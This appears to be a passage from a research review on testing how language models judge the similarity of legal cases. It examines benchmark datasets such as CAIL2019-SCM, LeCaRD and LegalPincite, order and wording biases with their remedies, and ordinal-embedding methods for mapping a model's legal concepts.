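Choosing candidates by resemblance makes the triplets hard, which is useful in a competition, but it also removes some of the triplets that would reveal most about a model's concepts. In the implant dispute, a program that selected candidates by shared words would find the coatings precedent but might never offer the bakery precedent, which a lawyer would probably pick. Selecting by shared elements could bring the bakery precedent back in, since both owners gave all their staff access, but Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they combined shared words and shared elements. If a candidate had to score well on both, few triplets will offer a choice between a case that matches in law and one that matches only in wording.

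In most of the remaining comparisons, both candidates resemble the reference case in wording and law. A system could get 70% of these right either by comparing guarantees and interest rates or by picking up any remaining differences in vocabulary, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

The paper also reports consensus labels without an agreement rate, so readers cannot calculate a noise ceiling. Suppose that on every triplet 65% of lawyers would favour one candidate, and that the label is the majority vote of three lawyers chosen at random. The vote would match the more popular answer about 72% of the time, so a model that always gave the popular answer would score about 72%, roughly what the winning team got. If 90% of lawyers favoured one candidate instead, the same model would score 97%, and the winning team's score would be far below the ceiling.

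"Agreement" could also mean that the annotators talked until they settled on an answer, or that Xiao and colleagues dropped triplets that stayed in dispute. Discussion can replace three independent judgments with the most confident annotator's view. Dropping disputed triplets would raise the ceiling on model accuracy but leave out the cases where lawyers weigh the facts differently, which are needed to study legal concepts.

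### The same format for language models

*LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 language models on 260 of these triplets. The models had to say which case was more similar to case A, answering only with the letter B or C. GPT-4 got 56.9% right and ChatGPT 55.0%.

A small open model, ChatGLM-6B, also scored 55.0%. Its answers had zero correlation with the labels, and all its published figures match those of a model that gives the same letter every time. One letter must therefore have been correct in 143 of the 260 triplets. GPT-4 got 148 right, just five more. Its accuracy, F1 score and correlation together imply that it gave one letter 245 times and the other 15 times. Those 15 answers can hardly show what GPT-4 understood about private loans in 2023.

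Some of the lowest scores reflect missing answers, which Dai and colleagues counted as wrong, rather than judgments about similarity. Several models, including some trained specially for law, gave no usable answer to any triplet. Fuzi-Mingcha, a Chinese legal model, got 43 of the 86 triplets it answered right, but the unanswered ones lowered its score to 16.5%, far below what guessing would achieve.

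*LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses a related format. Each of the 500 questions in its task 4-1 gives the model a query case and a list of candidates, and the model has to pick the most relevant candidate. The correct option is a case that the annotators of LeCaRD, a dataset of Chinese criminal cases, had marked as relevant. The wrong options are irrelevant cases drawn at random from the candidate pool. The paper's overview also lists CAIL as a source, but its description of the task mentions only LeCaRD.

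GPT-4 scored 35.8%, and the best result without worked examples was 37.0%. Guessing would give 25% if the questions have four options, as the published example does. These scores are low because random wrong options should make the questions easier than the private-loan triplets. A thief's case and a drunk driver's case, for example, differ in almost every important word.

Length probably explains part of this. The questions averaged 4,502 Chinese characters, and when a question was too long for a model, Li and colleagues cut text from the middle, where most of the candidates are. The top score came from InternLM-7B-Chat, which could take in only 2,048 tokens, so its input probably left out some of the cases it was choosing between. The results therefore don't establish that the models of 2023 lacked the relevant legal concepts. They are also no guide to the models of 2026, which can process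 far longer texts without difficulty.

### Graded relevance

LeCaRD is a retrieval dataset in which a system receives a query case and has to find the relevant cases in a pool. It has 107 query cases, each with 100 candidates, and a larger successor, LeCaRDv2, followed in 2024. According to Ma and colleagues, the experts who labelled LeCaRD considered whether two cases involved similar events and whether the law characterises them in a similar way. A pair scores 0 if neither matches, 1 if only the events match, 2 if only the legal characterisation matches, and 3 if both do.

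LeCaRD calls the events "material facts", which is confusing because lawyers normally use that term for facts that can change the result. In Ma and colleagues' example, a man who has often quarrelled with another finds a pretext to provoke him and beats him up. The events include the quarrels, the pretext and the injury. The legal characterisation is that he assaulted someone arbitrarily, caused a minor injury and disturbed public order.

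This two-part label comes closer to separating a surface match from a legal one than the other datasets' labels do. On a similar scale, the coatings precedent might get a 1 and the bakery precedent a 2. A researcher could look for LeCaRD queries with one candidate of each kind and turn them into anchored triplets. A model that kept choosing the candidates labeled 1 would be giving more weight to events than to their legal character.

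The labels would need careful interpretation because no expert compared the two candidates with each other. The candidate labelled 2 ranks above the one labelled 1 because the scoring rule gives a legal match twice as many points as a match in events. A lawyer looking at both cases might sometimes prefer the one with the closer events. The labels also don't fully separate legal similarity from similarity of events. For example, how badly someone was hurt is part of what happened and also helps determine the offence.

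### Getting expert-like labels from a model

Expert labels are expensive, so Ma and colleagues tried to produce LeCaRD's labels in stages with GPT-3.5. Legal professionals wrote worked examples that showed which facts mattered and why. For each new case, a search program found the two most similar examples and put them in the prompt. The model extracted the events from each case and derived the legal characterisation from them. It then compared the two cases on each point, using examples of matches and non-matches as a guide.

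The method agreed fairly well with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 for the legal characterisation and 0.62 for the events. Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered.

| Version of the method | Kappa, events | Kappa, legal characterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Examples chosen at random | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| No guidance on comparing the facts | 0.26 | 0.38 |
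| No guidance on extracting the facts | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| No guidance on either | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The complete version shows that GPT-3.5 could apply the experts' distinctions once it had them. The bottom row is better evidence of the distinctions it drew by itself, which did not much resemble the experts'. Even that row is hard to interpret, because LeCaRD's categories are unusual. A model could have sensible ideas about similarity without guessing where the boundary between "events" and "legal characterisation" lies.

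The complete version's agreement with the experts may also be somewhat inflated. The worked examples came from 40 of LeCaRD's 107 query cases, and Ma and colleagues describe comparing the model with the experts on all 107. For those 40, the model could have received an example built from the case it was judging.

Ma and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 of GPT-3.5's judgments and the analysis behind them. Its kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.69 for the legal characterisation and from 0.29 to 0.60 for the events.

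Ma and colleagues also tried the method on CAIL2019, with nine sets of expert examples. BERT, an early language model, reached an F-score of 0.750 after training on 20,000 labels produced by the method, slightly above the best previously reported result of 0.739. Before that training it scored 0.436, which is oddly low, given that Xiao and colleagues' BERT baseline got 67% of the test triplets right. Ma and colleagues also describe the data as including intellectual property and maritime disputes, whereas Xiao and colleagues used only private loan cases, so the two groups may have used different collections.

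Labels like these can help train a search engine, but they are a risky standard for a concept test. A researcher who graded a new model against them would be measuring how closely it agrees with GPT-3.5, which worked from the experts' examples, and any mistake the two models share would count as a correct answer.

### When the label is a citation

Courts cite earlier cases as part of their ordinary work, and these citations far outnumber the similarity labels that experts could produce. COLIEE, a recurring competition in legal retrieval, draws its case-law task from Federal Court of Canada decisions, and systems must find the earlier cases that a decision cited.

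But a court can cite a dissimilar case or fail to cite a similar one. The judge in the implant dispute might cite a divorce case for a rule about the burden of proof. The judge might cite the coatings precedent only to distinguish it, and might never mention the bakery precedent because neither side's lawyers had found it. Citation also runs in only one direction, because a court can't cite a later decision. Relevance differs from similarity too, since the divorce case is relevant to the implant dispute if it helps the judge decide it, but no lawyer would call the two cases similar.

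*TriBench-Ko* builds its precedent task from citations in Korean decisions. The model reads the facts of a dispute and a proposed set of relevant precedents, and answers whether the set is right. The correct precedents are those the original decision cited, and the wrong ones come from unrelated cases. Three attorneys reviewed the items, and the researchers dropped any the attorneys could not agree on.

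This was the hardest of the benchmark's four tasks for the 13 models tested, which included GPT-5.4. Their average F1 score, which here balances performance on true and false statements, was 0.534. It fell to 0.293 on items that test for omissions, where the false version leaves out something essential. Always answering "yes" would score 0.33 if half the statements were true. The models were evidently much worse at detecting a missing precedent than at rejecting an irrelevant one.

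That is a weakness in a legal research tool, but it is poor evidence about concepts of similarity, because a model can judge every listed case correctly without having learned that the court cited another. Most of the 13 models were also small, and the researchers limited every answer to 64 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

*LegalPincite* (Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza, 2026) uses citations to specific paragraphs rather than whole judgments. The Court of Justice of the European Union usually cites a particular paragraph of an earlier judgment, because one judgment can settle several unrelated questions. Its *Bosman* ruling on footballers' transfers dealt with at least four, including when the court may hear a case and whether the rules on free movement bind private bodies. A later case can match *Bosman* on only one of these questions, and a label on the whole ruling can't show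 which one.

The dataset uses these citations as labels, with the clues to each citation removed from the text. Its test set has 14,504 citing paragraphs and almost 594,000 candidates. For a small part of the data, two legal experts also judged whether a candidate paragraph contained the same rule as the citing one, either word for word or in a different or fuller form. The agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.42.

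These experts did not count a paragraph about the facts of a case as relevant, whereas in LeCaRD a match in the events alone earns a point. The same pair of texts could therefore be relevant in one dataset and irrelevant in the other without any labeling mistake. This is a good reason not to combine scores from the two into a measure of "legal similarity".

Rampisela and colleagues also compared wording. For each of 69 citing paragraphs, they found the candidate whose text overlapped most with it. In about 67% of cases, nobody had marked that candidate as relevant. This is limited evidence that legal relevance differs from verbal overlap, because each search covered about 472,000 candidates and only a handful were marked relevant. An unmarked paragraph will often have the most overlap simply because there are so many of them. Some of the unmarked paragraphs may also be relevant, since no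 expert had looked at most of them.

Their retrieval results suggest the opposite. Tf-idf, which uses no legal knowledge, put at least one cited paragraph in its top ten for 77% of the test queries. When the researchers re-sorted its results for the 69 paragraphs with three neural models, all three made the results worse, including one trained on EU legal texts. One possible reason is that judges repeat set phrases from the paragraphs they cite. Another, which Rampisela and colleagues raise, is that judges find cases with search engines and cite the top results. A model that learned to predict such citations would partly learn how an older search engine ranks cases.

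### When the label is a keyword

The Czech Constitutional Court's staff tag its decisions by hand from a list of 713 keywords. In *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels*, Novotna and Harasta (2025) treated two decisions as more similar the more keywords they shared, and gave rare keywords more weight. The court has no formal rules for tagging, its staff change, and new legal issues keep appearing, so two people may well tag the same kind of dispute differently.

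They estimate how often this approach would find no match. In a typical year, a decision has three keywords. The court uses some keywords more often than others, so its list is equivalent to one of about 118 equally used keywords. Two decisions would then share an average of 3 × 3 ÷ 118, or about 0.08, keywords, and the chance that they share none is about 93%.

That calculation treats each decision's keywords as independent draws from the list. Two rulings on the same question should share keywords far more often than independent draws would. The estimate does show that the labels are sparse, but it probably overstates how many similar pairs they miss.

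Novotna and Harasta used the labels to compare two ways of turning a decision into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A general model from OpenAI scored 0.190 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the ten nearest decisions, and a BERT model trained on the court's own decisions scored 0.090. They argue that the labels keep both scores low but that the difference between the models is reliable. This is reasonable if the tagging errors lower both scores equally. The comparison would be less fair if one model were better at recognising broad topics and the staff tended to tag by topic, because the labels would then favour that model.

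### What a concept test can take from these datasets

| Dataset | What a positive label means | Who supplied it | Where the candidates came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2019-SCM | This case is closer than the other one | At least three legal professionals | Cases with similar wording and elements |
| LeCaRD | The events, the legal characterisation or both match | Legal experts | A pool of 100 cases per query |
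| COLIEE | The court cited this case | The citing court | Canadian federal decisions |
| *TriBench-Ko* | The court cited this case | The citing court, with three attorneys checking | Cited cases and unrelated ones |
| LegalPincite | The court cited this paragraph | The citing court, with two experts checking a sample | All paragraphs of earlier EU judgments |
| Czech keywords | The decisions share distinctive keywords | Court staff | All the longer decisions of one court |

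Only CAIL2019-SCM records a direct choice between two candidates. It provides real disputes from one narrow field, lawyers' answers to compare with a model's, and a list of nine elements. A researcher could code each triplet by which candidate matches the reference case on the guarantee, the interest rate and the other elements, then check which of these matches predict a model's choices. Because the candidates often differ in several elements at once, the results would suggest, but not prove, which elements influence the model's choices.

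These benchmarks mainly lack individual experts' judgments. CAIL2019-SCM gives one agreed answer per triplet, and LeCaRD gives one score per pair. The released version of LegalPincite keeps only the expert-checked pairs that both experts accepted, although the earlier annotations behind it are public. With only the agreed answers, a researcher can't tell whether a model's answer that differs from the label is odd or is one that, say, a third of the profession would also give.

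A concept test also needs cases to recur. In 1,500 triplets about 30 cases, each case would appear about 150 times, sometimes as the reference and sometimes as a candidate. The answers would then constrain each other, and contradictions would show up. CAIL2019-SCM is not designed to make cases recur in this way. LeCaRD reuses each query case with many candidates, but its experts never judged the candidates against one another.

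Finally, the test needs pairs of cases that are similar in wording or in law, but not both. The pairs labeled 1 or 2 in LeCaRD provide some, and a researcher could find more among the private-loan cases by reversing Xiao and colleagues' method. For each reference case, one candidate should share most of the words but few of the elements, and the other should do the opposite. Several lawyers could then judge the new triplets independently, using a question that names the legal issue.

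## Effects of position, order and wording on a model's choices

Suppose a researcher asks a model about the implant dispute 100 times, always listing the coatings precedent first, and the model picks that precedent 80 times. The model might give industry more weight than access, or it might have position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. A model with position bias could give the same answers without comparing industries.

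Other features of a prompt can mislead in the same way. A model may favour whichever case is labelled "A". It may also favour the longer text, and a case about locked rooms, passwords and signed agreements takes more words to describe than one in which the owner took no such precautions. A researcher could then conclude that the security measures influenced the model's choice when the length of the text did. In a ranking task with 20 precedents, a model may make more use of those near the beginning and end of the prompt, so the ones in the middle will seem less legally similar.

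The order of facts within a case may matter too. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* that search models overemphasise the beginning of a passage and neglect relevant material later on. If a chatbot has a similar bias, and every summary starts with the industry and ends with who had access, its answers will overstate how much weight it gives to industry.

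### A simple model of position bias

A researcher can separate a model's preference from its position bias by asking each question in both orders. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a choice divided by the probability of the alternative. Each candidate has a real advantage over the other, and its position adds to that advantage or subtracts from it:

log-odds when listed first = advantage + position effect

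log-odds when listed second = advantage − position effect

Suppose a model picks the bakery precedent 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. Half their sum is the bakery precedent's advantage, 1.30, and half their difference is the position effect, 0.90. Converting the advantage back to a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.30), gives a corrected preference of about 79%. A plain average would give 75%, which is slightly too low because the same change in log-odds changes the percentage less near 100%.

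The formula suits language models well. Buchanan and Foster point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) that a model scores every possible next token, and that the relative odds of two tokens depend only on the gap between their scores and on the temperature. Economists have long used the same formula to describe how people choose. Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investments and found that changing an option's position could change the value a model attached to it. The models' order of preference stayed fairly stable, so the effect showed only when a model was nearly indifferent between options.

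The same position effect does very different amounts of damage depending on how close the comparison is. With an effect of 0.90, the formula predicts the following:

| Real advantage | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Chance that one run in each order gives conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 98% | 89% | 12% |
| 1.30 | 90% | 60% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 73% | 31% | 59% |

Combining both orders removes the bias from the average in all three rows, but the last row remains unreliable. With 20 runs in each order, its estimated advantage would have a margin of error of about 0.7, seven times the advantage itself. The researcher would need nearly 1,000 runs in each order to establish which precedent the model prefers. Setting the temperature to zero would make the problem worse, because the model would always pick whichever case came first and the two orders would produce a tie.

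Subtracting a single estimate of the position effect from every answer may not remove the effect. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of correction on decision models, which are fast models that return a probability for each option on a list and are used for jobs such as routing documents. The team trained its own decision model and compared its average accuracy with the share of questions it got right in every order they tried. The gap was 10.4 percentage points. After they corrected for the model's general preference for each position, the gap was 12.5 points, and a second correction of this kind left it at 10.4. They infer that order affects different questions differently. If the same holds for precedents, a researcher has to estimate the position effect separately for each triplet.

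### Close comparisons and unstable rankings

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested whether order biases models more when two texts are closely matched. They gave six small models pairs of texts in both orders. The pairs came from 200 school readings, which the models compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays. They used human ratings to measure how far apart the texts in each pair were. On the readings, GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text in both orders for 96% of the pairs in the quarter with the widest gaps, but for only 66% in the quarter with the narrowest. All six models followed this pattern on both collections.

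Brocai and Becker also looked for intransitive answers in groups of three texts, counting a pair as a tie if the model's choice changed when the two texts were swapped. They found almost no cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. In most of the intransitive groups, the model treated A and B as tied, and also B and C, but chose the same text from A and C in both orders. This pattern is reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

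An unstable model can still produce a fairly good ranking. Gemma-3-4B changed its answer on 78% of the pairs of readings when the order changed, and GPT-5.4-nano on only 22%, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Brocai and Becker conclude that overall inconsistency is a poor guide to how good a ranking is, because close pairs contribute little to the ranking.

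Position is most likely to decide the close triplets, in which two facts, such as open access and a shared industry, almost balance. A researcher can still get the broad outline of a model's similarity ordering, but measuring how much each fact counts is harder because it depends on these close calls.

A model that picks the first-listed case about half the time may still be unreliable, because random choices would give the same result. Bito, Ren and He (2026) found a less extreme version of this problem in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*. Three small models ranked lists of 25 films or books for a user, and each list appeared in 20 different orders. In the setting where they examined how often items from each position reached the top five, one correction method made those rates more even. But the rankings of the same films in different orders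 then agreed less, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.12, compared with 0.64 without the correction. Another method had the model pick the best item, removed it, reshuffled the rest and repeated. This raised tau to 0.83 but needed 25 passes per list instead of one.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that a model with almost no average bias can still make many choices that are similarly unstable. They had six open-weight models score texts on a five-point scale and varied the order in which the prompt listed the five scores. GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased, chose each position about equally often. But averaging its scores over ten balanced orders, instead of using one fixed order, changed which of four candidate texts scored highest for 21% to 38% of prompts, depending on the dataset. The range across all six models was 15% to 41%. Xu and colleagues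 reordered the scores, not the candidates, so these figures don't predict how often a model would change its choice of precedent.

### Larger models and longer deliberation

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, offer the strongest evidence that position bias is shrinking. They tested models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, putting the correct answer to every question in position A, then in B, C and D. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by up to 57 percentage points. GPT-5.2's varied by only 3.6 points when it answered directly. DeepSeek-V4's varied by 8.1 points, but by 1.5 when prompted to think step by step. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as nearly immune to position bias.

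They also hid a relevant document among 20 and moved it from the beginning to the end of the prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by no more than 2.7 points in any of the four languages tested, so a large model may be reasonably reliable at using a precedent in the middle of a 20-case list. Language can still matter, because GPT-5.2's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in Chinese varied by 21 points even with step-by-step reasoning. A researcher who uses the Chinese private-loan cases should therefore check for bias in Chinese.

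These results are weaker evidence about similarity judgments than they seem. When a model has learned the answer to a factual question, it gives the right option a much higher probability, and position can rarely change its choice. Average accuracy can also stay the same while some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Option A always came first, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the label from a preference for the position.

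Position bias is probably harder to prevent on questions of judgment than on questions of fact. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models were much less affected by it on factual questions than on questions about which answer people would prefer. The models consistently favoured the last option, possibly because they treated what came before it as preliminary reasoning and the option itself as the conclusion.

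More deliberation does not reliably improve models' judgment in general. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models on short scenarios written to trigger familiar human biases. Across 12,350 calls, with thinking allowances from 0 to 8,192 tokens, no model's bias reliably declined as it thought for longer. Xu and colleagues found an uneven pattern for position bias. On one dataset, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium cut their measure of the bias from 151 to 43, but high effort brought it back up to 58.

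### Order and question format in legal problems

Only two of the studies of order and wording described here used legal questions, and neither asked models to judge similarity. One of them, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), used 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Twenty model set-ups decided who should win after reading arguments that other models, acting as advocates, had written for each side. The quality of the arguments strongly affected the decisions. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which set-up was deciding.

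When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in part of the experiment, between 11% and 58% of decisions changed. Five set-ups significantly favoured the second party and two favoured the first. Others showed no overall preference for either party but still changed many decisions. GPT-5.1 at its higher reasoning setting, for instance, chose the first party 51% of the time but reached a different result in 17% of trials when the order was reversed.

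Some of those decisions would have changed anyway, because models don't always decide the same case the same way. Suttle and Lillis compare the reversals with how often each model gave its usual answer when it decided the cases without any arguments. With the larger thinking allowance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two such runs would disagree at most 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about 6%, of the time. Reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions, so order very likely had an effect. With the same allowance, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to about 15% of the time. Reversing the order changed 11% of its decisions, which could be ordinary randomness. The comparison is rough, because adding arguments might make a model more or less consistent.

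The 20 set-ups include ten pairs in which one version deliberated more than the other. The version that deliberated more changed more of its decisions when the order changed in seven pairs and fewer in two, and the versions tied in one. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they do not generally support the idea that deliberation reduces order effects on contested legal questions. The main exception is GPT-5-nano, which changed 58% of its decisions with minimal reasoning and 31% with more.

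Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, studied wording instead of order. They wrote questions about 138 insurance disputes in nine formats. In one dispute, a policy covers car accessories and an accident damages the owner's satellite navigation system. The model has to judge whether ordinary speakers would call the system an accessory. In some formats, the researchers asked whether the policy covered the loss, and in others whether it did not. Some formats required the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or to choose between lettered options.

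The researchers tested 15 models on 138 disputes, which gives 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. In 2,061 of them, the model's answer changed at least once across the nine formats. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because a single confusing format is enough for a combination to be counted. Four formats produced about two-thirds of the minority answers, and three of those four involved negation or disagreement. GPT-4 gave the same answer in at least eight of the nine formats for 68 of the 138 disputes. But even without those four formats, the model gave the same answer in all five remaining formats in only about a third of the combinations.

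None of the 15 models was a reasoning model, and most were small, so newer models may well handle awkward phrasing better. The finding still matters for writing similarity tests, because a researcher who tried only one wording would not have known that another would give a different result.

### Wording the similarity question

Researchers can use an anchored triplet to ask which precedent is more similar to the new dispute or which is more different. A model that answers "bakery" to the first question should normally answer "coatings" to the second. If it answers "bakery" both times, it may have overlooked the word "different", much as some models in the insurance study seemed to mishandle negation, or it may be picking the more striking case.

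An AI model that chooses the same precedent as both the most similar to a case and the most different from it is not necessarily making a mistake. If "similar" draws attention to the shared features in Tversky's model of similarity and "different" to the distinctive ones, a precedent with many of both could be the answer to both questions. Researchers could check whether such pairs of answers occur mostly with long, detailed cases, which have more features of both kinds.

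Telling the model which side it represents changes the task more openly. A model told to act for the implant company could reasonably pick the coatings precedent if it has learned or guesses that the owner won. That choice would be advocacy, so it wouldn't show how the model judges similarity. To measure the effect, the researcher can present each triplet three times, asking the model to answer once for the company, once for the competitor and once as a neutral judge.

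Suttle and Lillis tested how models respond to one-sided arguments. Each model first decided a case without arguments, then decided it again with only an argument for the opposite result. Qwen3-32B with thinking enabled changed its decision 93% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger allowance did so only 7% of the time. The study did not test named clients, and a client's name is much weaker than a full argument, but the gap suggests that models differ widely in how easily a prompt can sway them.

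The conversation so far can also affect a model's choices. When Suttle and Lillis included the model's original decision in the prompt along with the opposing argument, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger allowance changed its decision 55% of the time, compared with 11% when the original decision was left out. The GPT models changed their decisions less often when their original decision was included. It is safest to put each triplet in a new conversation and to avoid follow-ups such as "Are you sure?", which could produce a change that has little to do with the cases.

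Case outcomes can influence the choices of both people and models. To measure this influence, a researcher can use invented precedents and present each triplet with no outcomes, with one set of outcomes, and with those outcomes reversed. If the model prefers the bakery precedent only when the bakery lost, its choice depends on the outcome as well as on the facts.

### Remedies and their costs

Balancing the prompts is more reliable than asking a model to be fair. When Xu and colleagues told models to ignore the order of the options, the average position effect was still 99% of its original size. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced it to 92%. Showing worked examples at both ends of the scale reduced it to 66%, but the examples themselves could influence a similarity test, since each would show the model which facts to count.

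| Remedy | Prompts needed per triplet or ranking | What it corrects | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders | 2 | The average effect of position | Unreliable answers on close triplets |
| Both orders, with labels swapped separately | 4 | Position and label | The same |
| Both orders in three wordings | 6 | Position, and dependence on one phrase | Effects common to all three wordings |
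| Both orders, with short and long versions of both candidates | 8 | Position and length | Any meaning the extra words add |
| Every order of a ranking | 6 for three precedents, 24 for four, 120 for five | The average effect of order | Effects of which cases are on the list |

A researcher can swap the labels separately from the order of the cases by sometimes listing case B before case A. The researcher can then tell whether a model prefers the first case or the letter "A". Labels such as "the bakery case" avoid letters but draw attention to the industry.

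A researcher can test for effects of length with a design from *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), which concerns models that read images as well as text. The experiment used four versions of each question: all answers long, all answers short, only the correct answer long, and only the correct answer short. The correct answer stayed in the same position throughout, so position could not explain any difference. Legal cases are harder to lengthen because extra detail about a company's locks or contracts could be a material fact. Adding a paragraph on the company's history would usually be safer.

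Trying every order soon becomes impractical for rankings, but a few random orders achieve much of the benefit. For Liu and colleagues' model, averaging over two, four and eight random orders reduced the gap between average and worst-case accuracy from 10.4 points to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5. Xu and colleagues found that for models that benefited from reordering, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human scores that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Rotating a list so that each item appears once in each position is not always better than using random orders. On one difficult test, rotating ten options left a larger gap than eight random orders did, perhaps because rotation leaves most items next to the same neighbours.

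Order can also affect a model's choices more when the list is long. Liu and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's Decisions API sorted requests into categories. With four categories, its accuracy was 2.2% lower than its average when they counted only the requests it sorted correctly in every order they tried. With 151 categories, it was 55.8% lower. Splitting a long ranking task into triplets avoids this problem but requires many more questions.

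The most thorough remedy for order effects is to change the model itself. Liu and colleagues used tree attention, which makes the model process each option with the question but separately from the other options. The order then makes no difference, and average accuracy barely fell. But this method requires access to the model's internals, and a researcher who uses it is no longer testing the model that lawyers use. With a closed model, the nearest equivalent is to have the model rate each precedent against the new dispute in a separate conversation. Neither precedent then comes before the other, though in many pairs both will receive the same rating.

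Combining remedies multiplies the number of runs. Covering 30 cases that differ in three independent ways takes about 440 triplets. Asking each triplet in both orders, with both labellings and in three wordings, 20 times per version, would take 105,600 runs. Asking each triplet 20 times in each order, with labels and wordings assigned at random, would take 17,600. This still balances labels and wordings across the whole test, but it gives less information about how they affect any particular triplet.

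If the test allows the answer "equally similar", a cautious model may give that answer when a comparison is difficult. The researcher can instead require a choice and record a tie when reversing the order of the options changes which one the model chooses. A separate record of triplets whose answer changes with the wording is also useful, since those changes may reflect a different reading of the question rather than a close comparison.

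Results should include unstable triplets. Suppose a model gives stable answers to 70 triplets out of 100 and agrees with lawyers on 63 of them. Its agreement is 90% if the researcher drops the other 30, but 78% if the researcher counts each of them as half right. Reporting both figures, along with the number of unstable triplets, prevents a model from looking better just because it was inconsistent on the hard questions.

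Half the lawyers should also see the cases in one order and half in the other. If they too split over an unstable triplet, the two precedents are probably about equally close. If nearly all of them pick the bakery precedent while the model picks whichever case comes first, the model is giving little weight to a difference that lawyers find obvious.

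## Turning similarity choices into a map of concepts

An ordinal embedding turns several hundred triplet answers, balanced for order and wording, into a map. It places each case as a point so that, as far as possible, the distances between points match the "closer than" answers. If a model treats open access as the main distinction in trade-secret law, the cases with open access should cluster in one part of the map, whatever the industry.

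### Drawing the map

The program that draws the map receives only numbered items and answers such as "item 1 is closer to item 2 than to item 3", not the text of the cases. It starts by placing a point for each item at random. It then gives each answer a penalty that is large if the map contradicts the answer and small if the map agrees with it. It moves every point slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and repeats this until the total stops falling.

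The formula for the penalty is called a loss function. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, proposed one that later studies of language models have used. Suppose that for reference case *a*, the model chose *b* over *c*. Then

*p* = (μ + δ_ac) ÷ (2μ + δ_ab + δ_ac)

loss = ln(1 ÷ *p*)

where δ_ab is the squared distance between *a* and *b* on the map, δ_ac is the squared distance between *a* and *c*, and *p* is the probability that the map gives to the model's choice. The small positive constant μ keeps *p* from reaching 0 or 1 when two points coincide.

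Suppose a model picks the bakery precedent over the coatings precedent for the implant dispute, but the random start put the bakery point at a squared distance of 4 from the dispute and the coatings point at 1. With μ set to 1, *p* is (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 4 + 1), or 0.29, and the loss is 1.25. If the program moves the points until the two distances are swapped, *p* rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. But moving the bakery point also changes its distance from every other case, so improving the fit for some choices usually worsens it for others.

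Stochastic triplet embedding, another common method, uses *p* = e^(−δ_ab) ÷ (e^(−δ_ab) + e^(−δ_ac)). Here *p* depends on the difference between the two squared distances, whereas in the crowd kernel it depends mainly on their ratio.

A program that starts at random can get stuck in a poor arrangement that no small move improves. Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* by running eight methods on data with known true distances. Soft ordinal embedding consistently found a map that fitted nearly all the answers. When they added many wrong answers, it lost its advantage, and stochastic triplet embedding and one version of the crowd kernel did about as well. Answers from models and lawyers contain plenty of noise, so the choice among these three methods probably matters little. Running the program from several random starts is still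 worthwhile, since *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) warns that the result often depends on the start.

The researcher should hold out some answers when fitting the map, then check how many of them the map predicts. Otherwise, a map can look accurate because it has fitted the noise. With 440 answers, holding out a tenth leaves only 44 for the check, and an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. It is better to divide the answers into ten parts, hold out each part in turn and average the results.

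A map can recover real structure even when people often disagree. Tamuz and colleagues asked people which of two letters of the alphabet was more similar to a third, and two people agreed on a random triplet only 58% of the time. Yet a simple classifier could tell vowels from consonants using only the letters' positions on the map built from these answers. A researcher could use the same kind of test to check whether a model's map separates cases with open access from the rest.

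### How many answers and how many dimensions

*Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) proved that the number of random triplets needed for *n* items in *d* dimensions still grows according to the usual formula, *d* × *n* × log(*n*), when some answers are wrong. In the paper's bound, the extra prediction error from having too few answers shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

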